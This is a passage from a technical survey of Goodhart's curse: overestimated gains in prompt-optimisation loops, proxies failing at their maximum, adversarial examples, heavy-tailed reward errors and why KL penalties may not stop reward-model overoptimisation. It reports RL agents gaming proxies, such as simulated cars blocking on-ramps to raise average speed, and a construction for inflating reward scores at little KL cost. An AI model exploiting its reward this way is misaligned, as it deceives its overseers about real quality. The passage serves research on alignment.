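where κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four. If all the versions are really equal, b is zero and the overestimate is 1.03 standard deviations of η, the same as for four equal options in the previous section.

The overestimate grows when the program keeps only versions that appear to be improvements. Suppose a single new version is really worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise. The program will keep it only if the error in its favour is larger than that. When the program does keep it, the error averages about 1.5 standard deviations.

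If every new version is equally harmful and the program draws fresh questions in each generation, it accepts a worse instruction and records an improvement whenever luck outweighs the harm. Writing more versions per generation makes this more likely, so extra search does harm even though only level one is at work. Extra search helped in the million-draw example, but there the chooser had to take one of the draws. Here the program can keep the current instruction, which is better than all of the new ones. When rewrites vary in quality but are harmful on average, the program should accept one only if its measured gain exceeds a margin. If the noise is independent, the best margin is the average harm multiplied by Var(X)/Var(V). For example, if rewrites lower accuracy by 7 points on average with a standard deviation of 7, and the noise has a standard deviation of 8, the program should reject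 any measured gain below about 9 points.

Most rewrites did turn out to be harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC, but after that only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the instruction they would have replaced. Hu and Tang then tested their model on 72 changes that loops accepted in the first generation, when the questions were still fresh. With 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. The predictions were much less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77, the overestimate was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0.

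Hu and Tang wrote down the design and hypotheses of their main study before the first run. They used four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the score of the 16-question loops rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

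A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC, where the smallest model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K. Even the 16-question loops produced large real gains on TREC, although their scores overstated those gains.

Hu and Tang tried several rules meant to keep fewer bad changes than greedy acceptance does, including both of the remedies above, but neither remedy showed any sign of improving the result. One rule shrank each measured gain, using a prior from a separate pilot study, and accepted the best version only if its expected gain was positive. With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. The other chose the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. Neither difference was statistically significant.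 A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, where it lost 7 to 12 points of real gain because it rejected nearly everything.

The shrinkage rule did improve isolated decisions on fresh questions. Hu and Tang suspect that reusing the questions makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on the same questions, and later versions have to beat it. They call this *lock-in*, and it would explain why later accepted changes were overestimated by only 5.2 points when the model for fresh questions gives 9.7, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

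Hu and Tang found similar overestimates in two existing tools for improving instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA, which rewrites instructions in response to failures, showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On Banking77 it showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the held-out gain was about 1. With 256 questions, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set didn't lead to better instructions, because evaluating each one used more of the budget and GEPA could try far fewer. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of instructions, overestimated its gains by up to 7 points with 16 questions.

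None of the acceptance rules fixed the loops, but a developer can fairly easily correct the figure reported at the end. Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate the total gain after 19 generations in 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The true gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the total gain | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 |
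| The same, shrunk using the loop's own data | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Score on 16 untouched questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Score on 64 untouched questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Score on 128 untouched questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error, but partly because its mistakes on different tasks cancelled out. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other two tasks. It also couldn't remove the error from the current instruction's accumulated luck on the reused questions, because all the new versions share that error.

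Scoring the first and last instructions on the 64 untouched questions took 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth as many as the loop had already used. This removes the bias but leaves a typical error of nearly 6 points, about as large as the average gain. A developer would need a few hundred untouched questions to distinguish gains of a few points. Hu and Tang tested only changes to instructions, on tasks with fixed scoring rules. They expect a larger overestimate when a system's score also varies from one attempt to the next, as it often does for AI agents.

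## Why can a proxy that is accurate on average fail at its maximum?

At level one, noise makes the forecast too high, but the expected V still rises with U as long as V and X follow bell curves. At level two, that relationship changes at high U, which can happen even if the proxy contains no noise. The correlation between U and V across a whole population usually depends mostly on typical cases. Strong selection keeps only a few extreme cases, which may follow a different pattern.

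### A score that resets at 1,000

*The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* gives a simple example. U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with every value equally likely, and V is the remainder after dividing U by 1,000, so V equals U except when U is 1,000, where V is 0. This one exception among 1,001 values barely affects the correlation between U and V, which is 0.994, but it is also the option with the highest U.

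The correlation is much lower near the top. It is 0.12 among the 100 highest values of U and −0.52 among the ten highest.

Suppose someone draws k of these numbers at random and keeps the highest. When k is fairly large, the average U of the number kept is about 1,000 − 1,000/k. However, its V is 1,000 lower than its U whenever one of the draws is exactly 1,000, which happens with probability 1 − (1000/1001)ᵏ.

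| Draws k | Winner's U | Chance of drawing 1,000 | Winner's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.1% | 499 |
| 10 | 909 | 1% | 900 |
| 31 | 969 | 3% | 939 |
| 100 | 991 | 10% | 895 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 63% | 367 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The winner's average V peaks at 31 draws. After k draws, one more adds about 1,000/k² to the average U, but it also adds about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 in V, an average loss of about 1. The gain and loss are equal when k is about √1000, or 32. With 1,000 draws, the winner's average V is lower than that of a single random draw, even though U keeps rising, so this is overoptimisation.

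The averages combine two different outcomes. With 1,000 draws, V is zero 63% of the time and otherwise almost always above 990. Someone who tried the procedure a few times with 31 draws would probably see only good results.

### Correlated values with a boundary

In Garrabrant's other, less contrived example, U and V follow correlated bell curves, but only combinations with U² + V² < n are possible, so all points lie inside a disk of radius √n. If U and V have standard deviations of one and a correlation of 0.8, and n is 25, only about one draw in 5,000 would fall outside the disk without this limit, so the boundary hardly shows in ordinary data.

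Without the boundary, options with a given U would have an average V of 0.8U. The boundary limits V to at most √(25 − U²). This limit falls from 4 when U is 3 to 3 when U is 4 and 1.4 when U is 4.8, and it approaches zero as U approaches 5. When U is above about 3.9, the limit is lower than the average that the correlation predicts.

| Options drawn | Winner's V without the boundary | Winner's V with the boundary |
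|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Weak selection improves both U and V because they are correlated. Unlimited selection ends near U = 5 and V = 0, because the limits of what is possible then determine which point is selected. The average V over the whole disk is also zero, so unlimited selection loses all the V that weaker selection gained but does no worse than an average random draw. In the remainder example, by contrast, unlimited selection ends at the lowest possible V.

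*Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the boundary to separate the two levels. Level two appears only when the boundary is present, so the column without it shows only level one, where the winner's V is lower than its U but still rises with more draws.

Basketball shows the same difference. In the earlier example, height was an imperfect but useful guide to ability. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a disorder of the pituitary gland. He needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play at all. A line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would have predicted that he would play very well.

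Such a line can fail because it is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant mention curves that leave out terms that are small in the observed range but large outside it. It can also fail because conditions differ at the extreme, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In both cases, the data that would reveal the failure are rare until someone selects for high U.

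### When the proxy leaves something out

These examples assume that V is low where U is highest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a reason to expect this when the proxy omits part of what people value.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the true value V rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum. The designer cannot list everything that matters, so the proxy U depends on fewer than L attributes, though it may measure those perfectly.

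Suppose the system can raise U no further. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting U and spend the freed resources on an attribute that U includes. This would raise U, which contradicts the assumption. Every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use the sum of those two as U.

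Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the trade raises V, because the platform had too little revenue and engagement. After that, each gain in U lowers V. As U rises by its last 0.14 points, V falls by nearly 1.9 points and ends below where it started.

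Here the damage is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Under these conditions, V eventually falls below any given level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem covers every fixed proxy that omits an attribute and rises with those it includes, and it holds for every method of optimisation, even the one that lowers V least.

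The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the possible states with V above any given level must form a compact set.) This is guaranteed if three things hold:

- the value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute increases;
- the attributes contribute separately to V and to the use of resources;
- each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

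Competition for resources is not enough by itself to make a proxy fail at its maximum. If diversity and revenue could always be exchanged one for one and were always worth the same, the system could move everything into revenue without changing V.

Most things people value plausibly have diminishing returns. The assumption that an omitted attribute can fall far enough is more doubtful. A platform's content cannot be less diverse than one video shown to everybody, so the loss is limited, though a system that controlled food or medicine could do far more damage. The assumption that attributes always compete is also doubtful. Unhappy users may leave, which reduces revenue, so a system that maximised revenue might have to preserve some well-being.

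The theorem assumes that the system pursues a fixed proxy to its limit, but designers often revise a proxy or stop before then. The theorem also does not predict when V will start to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that V can keep rising for a time if the designer updates the proxy often enough and the system does not waste resources.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent must under-invest in any aspect of quality its evaluation omits. This is a weaker conclusion than the claim that the agent drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, but it is more plausible for real systems.

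### Five simulated tasks

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested whether a correlation seen in ordinary behaviour persists under optimisation. For each of five tasks, they chose an ordinary way of acting (the base policy) and checked that U and V were correlated in the situations it led to. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise U alone.

One task was a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. V is higher when total commuting time is lower, and U is average speed, which is normally higher when commutes are shorter. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the correlation between high speed and short commutes in their driving did not reveal this failure.

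| Task | V under the base policy | V after maximising U | V after training on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

V fell below the base policy's level in all five tasks. In two of them, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy neglected something that mattered. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from some decisions, and the insulin proxy weighted saving money above the patient's health. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the base policy, the best version raised V above the base level in every task, so the proxies were useful for moderate optimisation.

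The experiment does not show how common such failures are. Three of the tasks came from earlier work that had used them as examples of this problem, and the tomato task was designed as an illustration.

### Adversarial examples in neural networks

Neural networks that classify images are a clear example of a measure that is accurate on ordinary inputs but fails on inputs found by search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes *adversarial examples* as inputs altered by small changes, chosen to be as harmful as possible, so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

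In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) came closer to Goodhart's curse by maximising a network's confidence without starting from a real image. They altered images at random, kept those that raised the network's confidence that they showed a particular object, and repeated the process. One network misclassified only 0.94% of handwritten digits. Within 50 rounds, the search produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

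A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool. Its median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds of a search that altered pixels one by one, but it reached 88% after 5,000 rounds of a search that built images from regular patterns. Some of the patterned images contained a recognisable fragment of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search has to produce only the features that distinguish one class from the others. In ordinary photographs, those features appear together with the rest of the object.

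Inputs that are not obviously unusual can fool a network. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric 500-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. But they found misclassified points by moving a point along its own sphere in the direction that most increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, these were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

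Best-of-n selection would rarely find such errors, since 20 million random draws contained none, but the directed search found them in at most 1,000 steps. When each step uses what the previous one revealed, a search can therefore apply much more optimisation pressure than the number of options examined suggests.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a classifier misclassifies a small fixed fraction of points on these spheres, most of the correctly classified points must lie close to an error, and closer as the number of dimensions grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses doubt that this geometry is enough to explain adversarial examples in practice, because real images may have more structure than points spread evenly over a sphere.

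Sören Mind's *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (2017), a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital page, considers a case where V depends on complex features of the world and U is a neural network's estimate of them. An AI that adjusts the world to maximise U is then searching for adversarial examples. Mind thinks this requires many dimensions to adjust, which would explain why two simple bell curves don't show the problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) makes the same point about a network that tries to maximise a measure of value learned by another network.

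Adversarial examples can arise without an adversary. The failure belongs to level two if the chooser's own search finds the example, and to level three if someone else supplies it to serve their own goal.

In engineering design, a network that predicts how well designs will work can have a small average error and still rank the top designs wrongly. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for designing proteins, materials and other things from a fixed set of past tests. A common approach trains a network to predict how well a design will work, then changes the design step by step to raise the prediction. This can lead to designs unlike any in the data, where the network's errors may produce a high score. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that the data may also cover the best designs poorly. According to *On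 the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), success depends more on ranking the top designs correctly than on predicting accurately across all designs.

### Is this still Goodhart's law?

Some readers of *Goodhart Taxonomy* thought that level two stretched the term "Goodhart's law" too far. The post's example is a taste for sugar, which helped people's ancestors find nutritious food but makes people less healthy now that sugar is plentiful. One reader replied that sweet food was good for those ancestors, who would have benefited from modern snacks too. On this view, people are making an ordinary extrapolation error by applying a sound rule beyond the range where it was learned. The reader would reserve Goodhart's law for cases like artificial sweeteners, which separate sweetness from calories while keeping sweetness within the familiar range.

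Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between past data and present conditions is not always Goodhart's law. But if conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because somebody is optimising it, then the optimisation caused the failure. By this test, if a wind gauge fails in an unexpected storm, the failure is an ordinary case of extrapolation. It would be a case of Goodhart's law if a company used the gauge's readings to search for the windiest site and so ended up where the readings were wrong.

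The objection applies to only part of level two. In the remainder example, 1,000 is as common as any other number, and Gilmer and colleagues found their errors on the same spheres that supplied the training data. Both failures occurred within the range of the data, because the search favoured the rare points where the proxy was wrong.

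## When does more optimisation help, stop helping or do harm?

More search raised V in the million-draw example but destroyed it in the remainder example. On Arbital, Yudkowsky writes that the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". If U and V follow positively correlated bell curves, for instance, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. He finds a hint about the conditions in the example of an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Tiny molecular smiley faces would give the most smiles and almost no happiness, but the happiest world would still contain more smiles than usual. So the highest U comes with a low V, even though the highest V comes with a fairly high U.

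Later theorems give some of the missing conditions. Much depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### How rare are large errors?

Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an option scores 6. V alone reaches 6 about once in a billion draws. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much thicker tails, they exceed 6 about once in 200 draws. The option is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a large error. On average, such an option is worth about 0.7, and the other 5.3 is error.

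The next table compares these heavy-tailed errors with bell-curve errors that have the same standard deviation, about 1.73.

| Score U | Average V, heavy-tailed errors | Average V, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

At low scores the heavy-tailed proxy predicts value better, because most of its errors are small and a few very large ones account for much of the standard deviation. Someone who compared the two proxies on ordinary options would probably prefer it. But with this proxy, an option that scores 3 is worth more on average than one that scores 6, so choosing the highest score is not the best strategy.

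The same thing happens when someone draws n options and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Options drawn | Winner's V, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's V, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 2.43 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's V peaks at about 0.88 after some 20 draws. A million draws lose nearly all of that gain.

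To see why, consider all the options that score above a threshold t. An option with value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. The options that pass therefore include each value v in proportion to how common it is, multiplied by the probability of an error above t − v. Raising v by one lowers the required error by one. How much this helps depends on the tail:

- With bell-curve errors, it multiplies the chance of passing by a factor that grows with t, so stricter selection favours high V more and more strongly.
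- With exponential errors, the factor is the same at every high threshold. V rises at first and then levels off.
- With heavier tails, the factor approaches one. An option worth 2 is then hardly more likely to pass than an option worth 0, so the options that pass look like a random sample in terms of V.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves the exponential result for the case where V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the mean error is 0.1, the mean V levels off at about 0.90 however high the threshold goes.

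### Theorems for independent errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results for both extremes. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. They model optimisation as keeping only the options whose U exceeds a threshold t, and raising t without limit.

The result for light-tailed errors assumes that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) falls to zero as t grows, where X is the error. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition, but exponential errors do not. Under this condition, if the true value V has no upper limit, its average among the selected options grows without limit as selection becomes stronger.

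For heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues assume that X is *subexponential*, meaning that when two independent errors add up to something extremely large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. They also assume that V has a lighter tail than X by more than a factor of t. (Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above one.) The average V of the selected options then returns to its level before any selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

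Heavy-tailed errors are therefore harmless if V has a sufficiently heavier tail, because the highest scores then come mainly from real value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this for *power laws*, distributions whose tails shrink like a power of the size. When V and X follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation between U and V among the top options approaches one.

When the errors have a thicker tail than V, the correlation between score and V among the top-scoring options can become negative. When a power-law error exceeds some level x, the average excess is proportional to x. An option with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among the options that pass, those with the highest scores therefore tend to have the lowest V.

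El-Mhamdi and Hoang also calculated V numerically for log-normal errors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. V rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they warned that the calculations might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are subexponential and V was bounded, so by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, V must eventually return to its starting average.

V cannot end up below that average as long as the errors are independent. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. If the error is fixed at any value x, the options that pass are those with V above t − x, and removing the lowest values from a group cannot lower its average. This holds for every x, so it also holds for any mixture of error values.

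"Catastrophic" thus means that strong selection does no better than picking at random. It also does worse than moderate selection, because V falls from its peak, so this counts as overoptimisation. It leaves people worse off than not selecting at all only if the search itself used a lot of resources or a random option is already dangerous.

Level one is therefore not always mild. The advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy* to choose the largest proxy value works for bell curves, but independent noise with a heavy enough tail can remove the entire benefit of selection, even when there is no boundary, neglected attribute or adversary. Noise is still the cause, but the result looks like level two because the relation between U and V changes at high scores.

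### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then maximises

average U − β · KL,

where β sets the price of each nat of KL divergence. The hope is that the reward model is accurate enough near the original model's behaviour.

This works well in the ideal case where V and X are independent. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Since U = V + X, the multiplier is e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, V ends up with the same distribution as if the developer had optimised V itself with the same β. The errors use up some of the KL divergence but do not reduce V. If V starts as a standard bell curve, its average becomes 1/β, so a weaker penalty gives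 a higher average V. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

With heavy-tailed errors, e^(X/β) has an infinite average and no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target for average U, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays below the limit. They construct such a policy as follows.

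1. Choose a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of all replies that score above t to c/t, where c is some fixed number, and leave their relative probabilities unchanged.
3. The average U rises by about c or more, because each of these replies scores more than t.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/q], where q is the original probability of scoring above t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t rises.

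Suppose the scores follow the Student t distribution from before, in which about one reply in 900 million scores above 1,000. Making such replies 1% of the total raises the average score by about 15, while the new distribution diverges from the original by only 0.15 nats. Making replies that score above a million one in 10,000 of the total raises the average by about 150, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the scores followed a standard bell curve, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55, and 0.003 nats by at most 0.08.

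Meanwhile, V hardly changes. In the first case 99% of the replies are as good as before, and if the errors are independent, the other 1% are no better than average. A developer who watched the score and the KL divergence would see a huge rise in the score and only a small divergence from the original model.

This proves that such policies exist, but ordinary training may not find them. The model learns from replies sampled during training, which would rarely include one with a probability of one in 900 million. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could still raise V. They are more worried about methods that hold the KL divergence near a target, because the model can then keep raising its score by making rare errors more extreme. A real model's replies have limited length, so their scores cannot have an infinite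 tail, but the result still matters if the scores get large enough before they reach their limit.

### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, both small or medium-sized for 2024. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a language model from Meta.

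Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but Llama's texts are closer to the replies that a developer would optimise. Sampling reveals little about very rare replies, so the researchers also used an algorithm to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Llama was so unlikely to produce it that a model that produced it 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, with an average score only about 0.02 higher.

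These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though a better search might have found higher scores. The evidence is also indirect, because the results are about U and the theorems are about X. A light-tailed U usually means a light-tailed X, but X can still be heavy-tailed if another heavy tail cancels it out.

If the errors had been both light-tailed and independent of V, V should have kept rising, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on V, perhaps because features that a reward model overrates also make a reply worse. They do not rule out heavy-tailed errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models.

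### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Researchers do not all define the names for the possible outcomes in the same way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between U and V among the options that pass the threshold, and call the outcome weak if it is near zero and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi base their definitions mainly on V.

| Case | Correlation between U and V among the top options | Average V as the threshold rises |
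|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

If V lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent and follow a power law, V first rises as optimisation increases, then falls back to its average. This is strong Goodhart by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but only weak Goodhart by the 2025 definition, because V does not fall to its minimum.

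### What if the error depends on V?

Majka and El-Mhamdi first drop the assumption of independence for bell curves. Let V and X jointly follow bell curves with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average V of the options with U > m is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m.

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and independent errors (c = 0), the average V is about two thirds of the threshold. If c is 0.5, the share falls to 0.6, because options with high V also tend to have errors that raise their scores, so they need less V to pass. If c is −0.5, the share rises to 1, because options with high V tend to have errors that lower their scores, so they need more V to pass.

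Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X (a > b). This guarantees that a + c, the covariance between V and U, is positive, so V rises with more selection. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, because whether V rises or falls depends only on the sign of a + c. V can fall without limit only if a + c is negative, which means that higher U already went with lower V among ordinary options. When V and X are jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with V therefore keeps working under any amount of selection.

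In their other example, by contrast, stronger optimisation drives the average V of the selected options towards zero, its minimum. V is never negative and averages 1, and the errors follow a power law but tend to be larger when V is small. In one version, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², and the options that pass a high threshold m have an average V of about 1/m², or about 1/400 at a threshold of 20. If the errors have a somewhat lighter power-law tail, the average V falls even faster as the threshold rises, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the option is one of the worst.

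In that example the proxy systematically overrates bad options, which a developer might notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where checking for this bias would not help. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V, but their tails are thicker for worse options, so V falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* uses a similar idea, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose V follows a standard bell curve and the proxy is exact for every option with a positive V. For a negative V, the score is too high or too low by V⁴, with equal probability. An option that scores above 100 could in principle be worth more than 100, but almost all such options are worth less than −3, where the error is large enough to produce the score. Selecting for such high scores therefore does worse than picking at random,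 which would give an average value of zero.

Even when errors have light tails, more optimisation can stop increasing V if the errors depend on V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard bell curve. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. If the same noise applied everywhere, V would average a fifth of the score and grow without limit as the score rose. Removing the noise from the best options stops this growth, because the highest scores now come from mediocre options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that V tends to zero, but it actually tends to 1, because options near the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The example still shows that making a proxy more accurate for the best options can make the selected option worse.

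Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy's error is probably not independent of an option's true value in practice. Whatever causes the error often affects the value too, as when a persuasive falsehood misleads both the judge and the reader. The theorems for independent errors therefore show the effect of noise alone, and they don't guarantee that a proxy with light-tailed errors is safe.

### Right and wrong answers

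Errors that depend on V arise naturally when an answer is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The outcome depends mostly on the average scores when n is small, but on the tails of the score distributions when n is large.

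Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers follow one with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. Incorrect answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ].

This formula is only a rough guide, particularly for small n, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of scores among incorrect answers. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, but about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the reward model scores the correct one higher 71% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.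 A developer who measured only this accuracy would see little difference between the two reward models.

Accuracy can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall at first and rise later. Whether it rises or falls between one answer and two depends on whether a correct answer usually scores higher than an incorrect one. Its eventual direction depends on the tails of the score distributions, so a test with small n may wrongly predict the trend at large n. Even when accuracy eventually approaches 100%, the chance of choosing a wrong answer shrinks roughly as a power of n, whereas with a perfect checker it would shrink exponentially.

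In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the scores separately for each prompt. They find that best-of-n suits light tails and that heavy tails call for caution. "Heavy" has a different meaning here than in the similar result of Kwa and colleagues, because the scores have a fixed maximum and a heavy tail means that many replies score close to it. The method measures the tail of U, which does not by itself show whether the highest scores come from V or from error.

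### Harm without noise

A proxy that measures part of V perfectly can also do harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system takes resources from every attribute that the proxy omits. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that their theorem does not cover any V that has a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail in that case too.

Neth replaces this condition with two others. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest achievable V, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then gives a worse result than the best achievable one. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then gives a worse result than doing nothing.

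The content recommendation system from earlier shows the difference. Its V was highest, at 20, when all four attributes were equal, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the system starts. V started at 17.6 and could not exceed 17.3 without any diversity, so Actual Balance holds too, and V fell to 14.1. If all four attributes had started at 3, V would have started at 12, and maximising revenue and engagement would have raised it to 14.1, though the platform would still have missed most of the possible gain.

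Actual Balance is most plausible when the present situation is already fairly good in many respects. It concerns the final result of maximisation, so we can't use it to work out how far a system can optimise before V starts to fall.

### Can anyone find the turning point in advance?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will do worse than an agent that knows nothing about V, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy. But however little information is available, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", is a reason to expect a useful middle range of capability, but finding that range is a separate problem.

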